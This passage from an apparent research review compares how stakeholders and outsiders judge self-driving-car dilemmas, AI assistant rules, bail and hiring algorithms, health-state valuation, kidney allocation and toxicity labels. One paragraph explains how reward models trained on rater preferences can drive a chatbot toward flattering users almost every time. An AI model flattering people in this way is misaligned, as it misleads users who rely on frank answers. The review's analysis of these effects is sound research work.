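When participants imagined only the passenger's position, they rated the swerving car as somewhat more moral but would spend more on the car that didn't swerve. When they imagined both positions, they rated the swerving car as much more moral and would also spend more on it, so the conflict that Bonnefon and colleagues found between moral judgments and buying preferences disappeared.

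The first column also compares imagined stakeholders with imagined spectators. Participants would spend about £10,000 more on the swerving car when the passenger was a stranger rather than themselves, but their moral ratings hardly changed. As in Bonnefon's surveys, having a personal stake changed what participants wanted more than what they considered right. In a third experiment, however, participants who imagined a family member in the car with them and 20 pedestrians in its path rated the protective car as more moral.

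It is less clear why imagining both positions worked. Martin and colleagues say this gave participants even odds of being the passenger or a pedestrian, so neither car would be the safer choice for a selfish person. But the story does not mention odds. A reader who sees one passenger and ten pedestrians might well assume that she is equally likely to be any of the eleven. Her chance of dying would then be 1 in 11 if the car swerves and 10 in 11 if it doesn't, so she would choose the swerving car to save herself.

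The experiment is also an odd model of buying a car. A buyer is usually inside her own car, and when she is walking, other people's cars put her at risk. A scenario in which she is equally likely to be inside the car or in front of it is a sensible way to ask about a rule for all cars, but it is weak evidence of whether she would buy one that might kill her.

### Choosing a rule for an AI assistant

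Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested a veil of ignorance with small sums of real money in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*. Across five studies, 2,508 people in Britain did a tree-harvesting task. Each belonged to a group of four whose fields ranged from sparse to dense, and an AI assistant would help some of the members. Participants chose whether the assistant's principle would be to help the most disadvantaged members or to collect as many trees as possible, which in practice meant helping those who already had the best fields.

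Some participants knew which field they had when they chose, while the rest chose behind the veil and found out afterwards. Everyone was told that a bigger harvest would earn a bigger bonus, up to £1.50. In most of the studies, participants believed that the other three members were people, but they were computer programs.

The table shows how much more often people behind the veil chose to help the worst-off. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. A ratio of 2.6 means that if half of the people who knew their field chose this principle, about 72 percent of those behind the veil would.

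| People analyzed | Version of the task | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 209 | Written description | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 776 | Same, with more people | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 707 | Live computer game | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 213 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 196 | Principles labeled only "A" and "B" | No significant difference |

The two large studies give the most reliable estimates, and both found a moderate effect. The last row suggests that the wording mattered. Participants in that study saw charts of who would get what but did not read the words "most disadvantaged", and the veil made no detectable difference. The study was small, so it may have missed a weaker effect.

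Weidinger and colleagues then gave people a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another, hypothetical round. They focused mainly on people who had gained from their first choice and would now lose by repeating it. In the second study, 66 percent of those who had chosen to help the worst-off from behind the veil did so again, compared with 30 percent of those who had known their field. Weidinger and colleagues take this as evidence that people keep endorsing what they choose behind a veil. At least part of the gap has a simpler explanation. Many people who knew they had a sparse field probably chose to help the worst-off because it benefited them, so they would switch once it didn't.

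People behind the veil might have chosen this principle out of fairness or out of fear of getting a bad field. Weidinger and colleagues favor the fairness explanation. In the first study, mentioning fairness as a reason for the choice accounted for 51 percent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitude to risk accounted for 6.5 percent. But people gave their reasons after choosing and may have been justifying a cautious choice. The veil also had an effect when participants knew that the others were bots, which don't benefit from a fair share.

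In the crash experiments, imagining both positions led people to favor saving the greatest number, but in the harvest scenario the veil led them to favor the worst-off over the greatest total. Caution could explain both results. Someone who may be any of eleven people is safest if the car kills only one, and someone who may get the worst field is safest if the assistant helps whoever has it. This doesn't show that caution was the real motive, but it does mean that the veil doesn't always favor the same moral principle, because the principle people choose behind it depends on which outcomes they have reason to fear.

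No outsiders took part in the harvest studies, so they cannot show whether a stakeholder behind a veil of ignorance judges better than a spectator. The researchers told PsyPost (2023) that they had tested AI in very specific circumstances and that results might differ for other uses and regions.

### Imagined stakes and real ones

Participants in the crash experiments stood to lose less than even a £1.50 bonus. If people are more selfish when a danger is real, as players in dictator games were when the money was real, these experiments underestimate how much real passengers and pedestrians would disagree.

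But imagining a stake could also exaggerate the disagreement. Mayer's participants read "You are a pedestrian" under every picture, and some may have answered as they thought a pedestrian was supposed to. The birthday method would not detect this, because it only removes the fear of looking selfish. Outside the experiment, most participants both walked and rode in cars, and perhaps few thought of themselves as being on either side.

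Driving a virtual car is a step closer to real behavior. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) found in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* that drivers in virtual reality mostly steered to spare the greater number. Kallioinen and colleagues describe a study by Luzuriaga and colleagues in which people programming a self-driving car were more willing to endanger its occupants than people driving in a simulator were. The drivers in both studies, however, were in no physical danger.

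Like the money experiments, these methods leave out what real stakeholders know. A blind person who crosses a busy street every day may know things about how cars behave that students don't learn from being told to imagine standing there.

### Crash dilemmas as a guide to design

The best-known criticism of the Moral Machine is that its format produced some of its findings. Visitors had to choose one of two deaths and could not answer that the car should ignore age, sex or status. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) ran several studies with a revised format and concluded that the apparent wish to treat lives unequally came from the forced choice. Their conclusion casts less doubt on the preference for saving more lives, since a car could count everyone equally and still save five people rather than one.

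Real cars also rarely face a choice between two certain deaths. Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledged that their scenarios left out uncertainty about outcomes. When outcomes are uncertain, people may prefer something quite different. A survey of the debate, *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* (2023), cites research in which participants wanted the car to stay in its lane and brake hard, whether or not this gave the best outcome.

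Small details of the picture shown to participants can also affect their judgments. In one of Frank's studies, moving the passenger to the back seat raised the share of people in the passenger role who would sacrifice the pedestrian from 18 to 45 percent, although the passenger had no control over the car in either seat. In another, people were less likely to sacrifice a pedestrian who crossed at a red light. Frank and colleagues realized that participants may have thought the light was for the car. When they redrew the scene with separate signals for their laboratory study, people became much more likely to sacrifice the pedestrian who broke the rules. A carmaker that followed the first result might therefore have based its cars' behavior on a misunderstanding of the picture.

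Some researchers reply that such studies are not a blueprint for cars, but can show where people's intuitions conflict with moral theories and regulations (*How does the method change what we measure*, 2019). The German government's ethics commission on automated driving ruled out any distinction by age in an unavoidable accident, while the Moral Machine's visitors strongly favored the young. The commission also held that those who create the risk must not sacrifice uninvolved people, but most of Mayer's participants would have let the car kill one pedestrian to save several passengers. Finding such a conflict does not show whether the public or the commission is right.

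Bonnefon and colleagues give a stronger reply, which Kallioinen and colleagues repeat. They argue that crash dilemmas represent conflicts that appear only across many journeys. A car that gives cyclists more room may have to drive closer to oncoming trucks, which moves a little risk from the cyclists to its own passengers. Over millions of trips, how cars position themselves affects who dies, even though no single trip forces a choice between two deaths. Self-driving cars might reduce deaths overall while making pedestrians a larger share of the dead, and pedestrians and passengers could reasonably disagree about whether to accept that. On this view, comparing their judgments is useful even if Mayer's scenario with ten pedestrians never occurs.

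Newer research has moved toward ordinary traffic. *Goodness behind a wheel* studies moral judgment in realistic traffic simulations that vary the person acting, what the person does and what happens as a result. It also describes a "hybrid" approach that some scholars recommend, which combines lay people's intuitions with expert judgment. Experts would presumably have caught the misread traffic light, but they are also affected stakeholders because they ride in cars and cross streets.

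## Surveys on bail, work ratings and medical priorities

Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, convinced participants that they had a real stake, whereas people in the crash experiments only imagined having one. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. The researchers told them that the site was trying out an algorithm to decide who would earn its "Masters" qualification, which gives workers access to tasks that usually pay more.

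### Passing or failing a work qualification

Each worker first read how the site had developed the algorithm and saw a table of its error rates. In one version of the table, the rate was between 6 and 7 percent for every group. In the other, it varied widely, and was 2.6 percent for men but 10.7 percent for women. Workers said whether they expected to pass, then entered their ID, supposedly so that the algorithm could check their record, but a random draw decided who passed. The workers then rated the algorithm on six statements about its fairness. Afterwards, the researchers revealed that they had invented the story.

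Among the 579 workers in the analysis, those who failed rated the algorithm 1.04 points lower on a 7-point scale than those who passed (95 percent confidence interval 0.82 to 1.26). Seeing the unequal error rates lowered ratings by 0.41 points (0.18 to 0.64). Outcome favorability, or whether the decision went the rater's way, therefore mattered about two and a half times as much as a large disparity between groups. This comparison depends on the tables used, and a worse disparity might have mattered more. The table also didn't show whether the errors were failing good workers or passing bad ones, so some readers may not have realized that the disparity could disadvantage women.

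Because a random draw decided the results, the workers who failed were initially no less able than those who passed, and no more suspicious of algorithms. Their lower ratings could reflect self-interest, but they could also reflect what the workers learned about the algorithm. A worker with an excellent record who fails has apparently learned that the algorithm got at least one case wrong, and one of the six statements was that the process would make mistakes. This can't be the whole explanation, because failing also lowered ratings among the 153 workers who had expected to fail, though the evidence for that smaller group is weaker.

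The study had no spectators, so it shows the effect of winning or losing but not of being involved. The algorithm's average rating was 4.0, which implies about 4.5 among those who passed and 3.5 among those who failed. Outsiders might have given the same rating as either group, in which case only the other group's ratings would have differed from theirs. The gap of 1.04 points is therefore not a measure of moral bias in Croson and Konow's sense. It does suggest that a bank would get more favorable ratings of its scoring rule if it asked only current borrowers than if it also asked rejected applicants, because every current borrower had passed.

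The 70 workers who had studied beyond a bachelor's degree barely changed their ratings when they failed. Wang and colleagues suggest that education helps people look beyond their own interests, but perhaps these workers cared less about a qualification for small online tasks. Women reacted more strongly than men to failing, but Wang and colleagues detected no difference between women's and men's reactions to the table with four times as many errors for women.

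### Attending a bail hearing

Researchers cannot randomly assign people years of experience with the courts, so Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues (2022), in *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, asked 329 Americans what experience they already had. The survey described an algorithm modeled on COMPAS, a tool that courts in several American jurisdictions use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Respondents rated how fair it would be for bail decisions to use each of eight facts about the defendant, including the current charge, earlier offenses, age and race.

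The table shows the difference in ratings, on a 7-point scale, between people with each experience and people without it, after adjusting for politics and demographics. Negative numbers mean that people with the experience thought it was less fair to use the facts.

| Experience | Share of respondents | All eight facts | Juvenile felonies | Juvenile misdemeanors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attended a bail hearing | 14.6% | −0.26 | −0.82 | −0.70 |
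| Served on a jury | 22.5% | +0.04 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Had a friend or relative in a law or crime field | 23.1% | −0.01 | −0.25 | −0.03 |
| Worked or studied in such a field | 7.6% | −0.09 | −0.18 | −0.01 |
| Had heard of COMPAS | 6.7% | −0.03 | +0.25 | +0.03 |

Only the −0.82 and the −0.70 are statistically significant. The survey tested 40 combinations of an experience and a fact, so a couple of results could pass the usual 5 percent threshold by luck. But both passed a stricter 1 percent threshold and concern closely related facts, so luck is a less likely explanation. The survey was too small to rule out moderate differences for people who worked in law or had heard of COMPAS.

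The difference is harder to interpret. About 48 respondents had attended a hearing, and they weren't asked why. Some may have been defendants, and others relatives, victims, lawyers or students. The experience may have changed their views, or people with different views may be more likely to attend a hearing. Standpoint theorists might expect people close to the bail system to notice problems that others miss, but the survey doesn't show whether these respondents knew something about juvenile records or were reacting to a bad experience in court.

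Politics had a broader association with the ratings. For each step from very liberal to very conservative on a five-point scale, people rated the use of the eight facts 0.24 points fairer on average, or about one point between the extremes. But all the political groups ranked the eight facts in nearly the same order. For juvenile felonies, the difference between people who had attended a hearing and those who hadn't was slightly larger than the difference associated with two steps on the political scale.

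A survey of the general public would barely reflect the views of people who have attended hearings. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues deliberately recruited former jurors, crime victims and people who had been to prison, but only about one in seven respondents had been to a hearing. If one-seventh of a sample gives ratings 0.82 points lower than everyone else, the overall average falls by only 0.12.

### How health economists put a number on illness

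Medical researchers have argued for decades about whether to ask patients or the public how bad an illness is. The dispute matters because health services cannot pay for every treatment, and many agencies compare treatments by the quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) they add. A year in full health counts as one QALY, and a year in worse health, such as one spent in constant pain, counts as a fraction that someone has to set.

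The usual starting point is a questionnaire called EQ-5D, in which patients report problems with mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety or depression. Each has three levels of severity, which gives 243 possible health states. A "value set" gives each state a number, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead.

*Swedish experience-based value sets for EQ-5D health states* lists several ways to assign a number to a health state. In a time trade-off, a person considers living for ten years in the state and says how many years in full health would be equally good. If the answer is eight, the state is worth 8/10, or 0.8. In a standard gamble, the person chooses between staying in the state and taking a treatment that either restores full health or kills. Someone who would accept up to a 20 percent risk of death also values the state at 0.8.

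Comparisons of patients with the public often change two things at once. As *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* points out, whom to ask is a separate question from whether they should value their own health or a state that somebody describes to them:

| | Values their own current health | Values a described state |
|---|---|---|
| General public | Experience-based value sets | Conventional value sets |
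| Patients | Valuations of one's own illness | Patients' valuations of imagined states |

People living with a condition usually rate it as less bad than the public does when imagining it. Much of the Swedish evidence comes from a survey in which more than 45,000 people valued their own health. Their time trade-off values run from 0.34 for the worst state to 0.97 for the best, according to *Predictive ability of the American Society of Anaesthesiologists physical status classification system*. Nearly every kind of problem lowered these values less than it had in a British study of imagined states. But the two studies took place in different countries and about a decade apart, so experience may not explain the whole difference.

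Higher ratings do not always help patients. Suppose the public values life with a certain disability at 0.5 and people who have it value it at 0.8 (invented figures). A cure that lasts ten years gains 5 QALYs by the public's values but 2 by the patients'. A treatment that adds ten years of life but leaves the disability gains 5 QALYs by the public's values and 8 by the patients'. An agency that switched to patients' values would therefore value cures less and life-extending treatment for disabled people more.

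### Why patients rate their condition as less bad

One explanation is that people adapt to disability. *Defining health-related quality of life for young wheelchair users* explains that when members of the public imagine a disability, they concentrate on the change from their present health. They picture losing the use of their legs, whereas someone who has used a wheelchair for ten years may have found work, sports and friendships that fit around it. If this explanation is right, the public may judge life in the first month of a disability fairly accurately but be badly wrong about the tenth year.

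Patients may also know more about the condition. A healthy person who reads "some problems with usual activities" has to guess what that involves, while a patient knows which activities are difficult. If missing facts explained the whole gap, good descriptions should close it, much as facts about pollution brought the two sides closer in Konow's disputes.

Illness may instead have lowered patients' expectations. Someone who has been in pain for years may call a week good because it was better than the week before, or better than other patients' weeks. The higher rating would then reflect what the person has learned to put up with. Brighouse and Fleurbaey raised a similar problem about women who accept their own subordination.

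If patients know more, an agency has good reason to prefer their ratings, but if they have given up hoping for anything better, their ratings may hide how much they need treatment. Successful adaptation is the most difficult case, because the improvement in a patient's life is real but may have taken years of effort. A rating of 0.8 is compatible with all three explanations. People who have recovered could help distinguish them, since they have lived with and without the condition, although they would have to rely on memory.

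*Whom should we ask?* reviewed 82 articles and grouped the arguments for using patients' values into 16 themes and the arguments for using the public's values into 19.

### England's rule and Sweden's

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments for the National Health Service, uses the public's values. *Defining health-related quality of life for young wheelchair users* reports that NICE does this so that society's resources go where the general population thinks they matter. *Do socio-demographic characteristics and/or health status explain the magnitude of differences* gives the related argument that the public pays for most health systems. It also gives the opposing argument that these systems exist to improve the health of patients, who understand their own health better than people who can only imagine it. Both arguments could be correct,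 because paying for a health system could give the public the right to decide even if patients judge more accurately.

NICE has recently updated the values it assigns to health states, but it still takes them from the general public. The old value set relied on data from the 1990s, and NICE warned that it might no longer meet the requirement that such studies reflect the general population. According to NICE (2025), researchers planned to have 1,200 members of the public judge health states for the new set, which uses a version of EQ-5D with five levels of severity instead of three. NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the new set, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, by the British pharmaceutical industry's association (ABPI). In its consultation, NICE promised to reduce any negative impact of the change by promoting existing flexibilities in its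 methods.

*Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the health economics research organization OHE, notes that the tasks ask the people who supply these values to consider their own health from a personal perspective. They therefore answer as imaginary patients, like the students whom Mayer and colleagues told to imagine being pedestrians. Healthy respondents lack a patient's experience, but they are not judging as disinterested outsiders.

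The new values may make life-extending drugs for terminal cancer look better value for money, but NICE has given end-of-life treatments relatively lower priority since it began using a broader measure of severity. OHE describes this as a puzzle because NICE justified both changes by the public's preferences. OHE's explanation is that researchers had asked people different questions: how many years of their own lives they would give up to avoid an illness, and which patients they think should come first.

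In Sweden, the Dental and Pharmaceutical Benefits Agency (TLV) decides which medicines the state subsidizes. Its current guidelines on subsidies and pricing, *Allmänna riktlinjer för subvention och prissättning av läkemedel* (2026), took effect on 1 October 2026. They require quality-of-life weights to start from asking patients in the relevant condition how they experience their health. Patients may value their health directly, for example through a time trade-off, or fill in a questionnaire such as EQ-5D.

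Sweden and England differ less than they first appear to. In England, too, patients fill in the questionnaire, and the public's values are used only to convert their answers into numbers. As worded, the Swedish rule guarantees that patients describe their condition, but it leaves open who decides how bad that condition is. The guidelines require a company using a questionnaire to state which valuation system it used, but they do not require the values to come from patients. Sweden also has a value set based on the general public, which Sun, Chuang and colleagues (2022) built from 785 interviews in *Estimating a social value set for EQ-5D-5L in Sweden*.

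Direct valuation by patients could also work against them. TLV accepts a higher cost per QALY for more severe conditions, and it may consider lost QALYs when judging severity. Patients who have adapted well might therefore lower both the estimated benefit of a cure and the price the agency will accept for it. The agency also considers symptoms and limits on activity, which should make this less likely.

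### Turning strangers' judgments into kidney priorities

In organ transplantation, researchers have surveyed the public and programmed an algorithm with the answers. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) deals with kidney exchanges, in which a patient whose willing donor is incompatible can trade donors with another patient in the same position. An algorithm searches for the set of trades that allows the most transplants. Several sets often tie, and the researchers wanted to use laypeople's judgments to break the ties.

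They first asked 100 online workers which facts about patients a kidney waiting list policy should consider. Age came up most, with 80 mentions in favor and 10 against, though the question had used it as an example. Health habits such as drinking received 53 mentions in favor, and general health received 44. Another 289 workers then each judged all 28 possible pairs of eight patient profiles that differed in these three respects, choosing between the two patients in each pair.

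A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turned the choices into scores. If two patients have scores *a* and *b*, the model predicts that a randomly chosen worker will pick the first with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). Five of the eight profiles came out as follows:

| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 30, rarely drank, otherwise healthy | 94.0% | 1.00 |
| Aged 30, rarely drank, skin cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.24 |
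| Aged 70, rarely drank, otherwise healthy | 56.1% | 0.07 |
| Aged 30, drank heavily, skin cancer in remission | 43.5% | 0.04 |
| Aged 70, drank heavily, skin cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

The first two scores imply that about 81 percent of workers would choose the healthy 30-year-old over the one who had had cancer (1.00/1.24 ≈ 0.81). They do not mean that saving the healthy patient is four times as important. Freedman and colleagues therefore never let the scores override the number of transplants.

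Breaking ties this way made a large difference to who was matched in 20 simulations of five years each. Both the ordinary algorithm and the new one matched about 62 percent of patients overall. The ordinary one treated all profiles alike, whereas the new one matched patients with the best profile nearly twice as often as those with the worst. Almost all of the change affected pairs that are hard to match, such as those in which the patient has blood type O and can take a kidney only from a type O donor. A 70-year-old in such a pair who used to drink heavily would have lost much of her chance of a transplant because of strangers' opinions of her.

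Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using these scores in a real exchange. They say that patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff should have input, and that whoever sets the priorities needs expert advice, for example on the prognosis for skin cancer in remission. Also, the workers imagined giving a single kidney to someone on a waiting list, whereas every patient in an exchange brings a donor who gives a kidney to someone else. People might think that bringing a donor entitles even a heavy drinker to an equal chance.

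In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) raise a different doubt, about whether such models capture how people reason at all. They interviewed 20 Americans from the general public about who should receive a kidney. Ten used cutoffs or other rules that a simple weighted sum would miss. Some, for instance, ignored time on the waiting list until it approached five years, because they had heard that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Others cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many.

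People could also give the same answer for different reasons. Some interviewees counted heavy drinking against a patient because it suggested the patient would not look after the new kidney. Others thought that people who had damaged their own health deserved less help. A survey that records only the choice cannot distinguish these views, though they might lead to opposite verdicts on a patient who has been sober for ten years. Four interviewees changed their minds during the conversation and six were unsure of their judgments, some because they wanted to know more about the patients.

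Twenty interviews are too few to show how common these ways of thinking are. The objection about cutoffs also weakens the kidney simulations only to a limited extent, because Freedman and colleagues found that only the ranking of the eight profiles mattered. When they replaced the scores with nearly equal ones in the same order, the results hardly changed. A real system would need to rank patients by their exact ages and years of waiting, and the wrong formula could put them in the wrong order.

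Researchers have already begun to use laypeople's choices as a standard for judging AI. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave kidney dilemmas to several language models that have since been replaced, including GPT-4o. People chose the less popular patient 17 percent of the time, but no model in that comparison did so more than about 6 percent of the time. Training on a small set of human decisions brought the models closer to the public's choices, but nobody had checked whether kidney patients agreed with those choices.

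Other studies suggest that the choice of judges matters. Keswani and colleagues cite research by Krütli and colleagues, who asked ethicists, health professionals and members of the public to evaluate policies for allocating organs and found significant differences between the groups. In separate studies, kidney patients in Britain and Australia thought both medical facts and characteristics such as age were relevant, but disagreed about how to balance the benefit of a transplant against equal access. Those studies did not use the American workers' 28 comparisons, so they can't show whether patients would have ranked the eight profiles differently.

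### Telling self-interest, experience and group membership apart

Belonging to a group can affect a person's judgment even when its members share no history. In *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models*, Gemalmaz and Yin (2024) had online workers play small business owners applying for loans. In the first of three experiments, a random draw put each player in a "red" or a "blue" group. One version of the bank's AI model approved blue applicants 20 percentage points less often than red applicants with the same credit score. Players could see how the model treated both groups, and they rated it less fair when it disfavored their own.

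The players had belonged to their groups for only a few minutes, so they cannot have learned anything about discrimination from membership. But blue players also had more of their own applications refused, so the experiment does not separate the effect of group loyalty from that of annoyance at losing. The biased model did not make players less willing to keep applying or to pay to improve their credit scores. A real bank therefore shouldn't take a steady flow of applications as a sign that applicants consider its scoring fair.

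Outside the laboratory, interests, experience and beliefs are harder to separate. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, asked 1,193 people about algorithms that assist with hiring or bail. Each read about an algorithm that favored historically marginalized groups, favored privileged groups, or treated everyone alike. For bail, members of racial minorities rated the algorithm favoring marginalized groups as positively as the neutral one, while members of the dominant racial group rated it as negatively as the one favoring privileged groups. For hiring, the split was between liberals and conservatives.

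Self-interest alone does not explain this pattern, because members of the dominant racial group also condemned algorithms that favored the privileged. Lima and colleagues trace the disagreement to different beliefs about who, if anyone, is marginalized. Those beliefs may come from personal experience or politics, and some may be convenient for the people who hold them. Some participants read two paragraphs about past and continuing discrimination before giving their ratings, but this made no difference to their views. Information had much more effect in the disputes Konow studied, where it described what a policy would do to each side.

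Self-interest also does not easily explain the results of the bail survey with the eight facts. White respondents rated the use of juvenile felonies as less fair than other respondents did, although young people of color are more likely to be arrested in the United States. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggest that white respondents may have known about this disparity and wanted to give an acceptable answer.

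Wang and colleagues used a random draw to measure the effect of winning or losing. The effect of experience is harder to isolate because people who have been through a bail hearing or a long illness differ from others in many ways, and statistical adjustment removes only the differences that a survey measured, such as age or politics. A lender could learn more by asking applicants and outsiders the same questions about its scoring rule before and after it makes its decisions. If the views of refused applicants changed more than those of approved applicants and outsiders, the refusal would be the likely cause. Any disagreement between applicants and outsiders in the first round could not come from the decisions, but it could come from the applicants' hopes of getting a loan as well as their knowledge of living without one.

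## Who rates what chatbots say: outsiders, users and the people talked about

Chatbot developers collect far more human judgments than any survey of loan applicants does, because they train their models on people's ratings. They use labels, such as "toxic" or 7 out of 10, to train a classifier, which predicts how people would label a new text. They use comparisons between answers to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

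Reward models often rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which Freedman and colleagues used to rank kidney patients. If raters prefer a flattering answer to a frank one 60 percent of the time, the flattering answer gets 1.5 times the frank one's score, since 1.5/(1.5 + 1) = 0.6. Training then pushes the chatbot toward whichever answer scores higher, so unless something else holds it back, it can end up flattering people nearly every time instead of 60 percent of the time.

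It therefore matters who the raters are. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a joke about wheelchair users. A paid rater has nothing at stake, and the person who asked wants to laugh. A wheelchair user is affected by what other people find funny, but may never see the answer.

### Raters who belong to the group a text is about

The first large studies of this difference dealt with filters for abusive comments on websites, before chatbots were in wide use. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, asked 17,280 American online workers to rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Each person rated 20 comments. Five people rated each comment, and all five gave the same rating to only 15 percent of the comments.

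The 29 percent of participants who said they had been the target of toxic content had 1.48 times the odds of calling a comment toxic, compared with other people with the same demographics and opinions. If 30 percent of the others flagged a comment, about 39 percent of past targets would. People who had seen toxic content online had 0.78 times the odds of people who hadn't, which would lower the 30 percent to 25. Multiplying the two ratios gives about 1.15 for someone who has both seen toxic content and been its target, so seeing it may partly offset the effect of being targeted.

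Kumar and colleagues suggest that targets empathize with other victims and that witnesses become desensitized. Both explanations are plausible, but the participants reported their experiences after rating the comments. Someone who had just called ten comments toxic may have more easily remembered being a target. Other traits mattered as much or more. The odds ratio was 1.64 for LGBTQ+ participants and 1.84 for people to whom religion was very important, compared with people to whom it was not important.

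In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) compared how different groups of raters labelled the same 25,500 comments from a defunct platform for discussing the news. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people and the rest mentioned neither. Five African American raters, five LGBTQ raters and five control raters who belonged to neither group judged each comment. The table shows each group's odds of applying a label relative to the control raters' odds, so 1 means no difference.

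| Label | LGBTQ raters | African American raters |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 1.04 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Identity attack | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| Insult | 1.08 | 0.94 |
| Profanity | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Threat | 1.22 | 1.40 |

Most of these differences are tiny, and African American raters were slightly less likely than the control raters to see an insult. The differences are small partly because every group rated all the comments, though only a third were chosen for mentioning that group, and partly because disagreements in opposite directions canceled out. On about 12 percent of the comments, African American raters' average toxicity rating differed from the control raters' by at least one point on a four-point scale, and the figure for LGBTQ raters was almost the same. The control raters rated more of these disputed comments toxic than either other group did.

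For example, four of the five control raters flagged the comment "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family", but none of the LGBTQ raters did. A filter meant to protect gay people might remove this worried relative's comment if it were trained on the control raters' labels. The opposite happened with a comment that mentioned, as if in passing, that a killer was black and the victims white. All five African American raters called it toxic, but no control rater did.

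Goyal and colleagues picked such examples from the hundred comments with the largest gaps. With only five raters on each side, some large gaps will be due to chance. But 71 percent of comments with a gap of at least one point mentioned a group's identity, compared with about half of those on which the averages matched exactly. This suggests that group membership made a difference, although comments about identity may also divide people within each group.

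Goyal and colleagues also trained a separate classifier on each group's labels and measured how often it scored a toxic comment above a harmless one, which guessing would do half the time. On HateCheck, a hate speech test, the classifier trained on LGBTQ raters' labels was right 79 percent of the time, the control group's 75 percent and the African American group's 71 percent. The order was reversed on a test made from the same news comments as the training data, where the LGBTQ group's classifier scored 87 percent, the control group's 90 percent and the African American group's 91 percent. They point out that people had labeled the tests too, so which classifier looked best depended on who those people were.

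Disabled raters differed from other raters in a more consistent direction. Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, collected 175 ableist comments (those prejudiced against disabled people) and 25 harmless ones. On a 10-point toxicity scale, 130 disabled Americans gave the ableist comments an average of 7.07, while 60 Americans without disabilities gave them 6.01. The two groups rated the harmless comments about the same, at 2.55 and 2.44, so the disabled raters were not just harsher about everything.

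The way the researchers found the comments probably affected this result. They searched social media for posts in which disabled people had called out remarks as offensive, and added incidents that disabled people had reported in earlier research, so at least one disabled person had often objected to a remark before anyone rated it. By contrast, Goyal's team sampled comments that mentioned a group, whether or not anyone in it had complained, and found disagreements in both directions. The study of ableism is good evidence that outsiders underrate how hurtful some remarks are to disabled people. It is much weaker evidence of how often outsiders take offense on disabled people's behalf when disabled people would not.

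Phutane and colleagues also had language models rate the comments, and the models scored some too low and others too high. They tended to miss insults phrased as compliments. Disabled raters gave "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" a toxicity of 9.67, while GPT-4 gave it 3.80. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave an ableism score of 6.6 to a comment explaining that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur, while disabled raters gave it 1.33. Newer models have replaced both, but the second error shows that people who write such explanations also have a stake in these ratings, because a filter that acts on such a score would remove their comments.

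Even a disabled rater may be an outsider to a particular remark. The disabled participants included people with psychological, physical, visual and hearing disabilities, and a deaf person has no special experience of what autistic people are told. The wording of the question matters too. *Disability Across Cultures* (2025), an audit of Western and Indian language models, uses a similar survey, which asks people to suppose a disabled person has come across a comment such as "Life is not worth living if you can't walk." This invites an outsider to imagine the target's position, as Smith's spectator would. But the survey then asks "Why is this comment ableist?", which leaves little room for a rater who thinks it isn't.

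### How a majority vote erases a minority's judgment

Developers usually need one label per text, so they combine several people's ratings. Suppose ten people rate a remark about a religious minority, and two of them belong to that minority. Those two flag the remark as an attack because they recognize a phrase that people have used to threaten them. The other eight see an ordinary sentence and rate it acceptable. By majority vote the label is "acceptable", and the classifier learns the same thing from this example as it would have if all ten had rated the remark acceptable.

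Hiring more raters doesn't help. If a thousand people judge the remark and 200 belong to the minority, the vote is 800 to 200, and the wrong answer only looks more certain. Smaller groups do even worse. If a group makes up 5 percent of the raters and five randomly chosen people judge each text, its members will form a majority on about one text in 860.

A majority vote works well when raters are trying to report the same fact and make independent mistakes. If two of ten people misread a blurry street number, the other eight should outvote them. The vote on the threatening phrase fails because the two dissenters know something the others don't. Nobody can tell these cases apart from the vote count alone, so someone has to judge whether the dissenters are mistaken or better informed.

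Gordon and colleagues (2022) designed *Jury Learning* to make that decision explicit. Their system first trains a model to predict how each rater in a dataset would label any text. The developer then specifies a jury, such as twelve people of whom six are women and four are Black. The system picks raters who fit that description, predicts each one's label and combines the predictions into a verdict. It can repeat this with other raters who fit, so the result doesn't depend on a few individuals.

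If everyone judged the remark about the religious minority as their group did before, a jury of two members of the minority and ten outsiders would pass it, but a jury of seven members and five outsiders would flag it. The developer can also see how the jurors split, which a single label doesn't show. When Gordon and colleagues asked online community moderators to choose juries, the moderators' choices changed 14 percent of the classifications.

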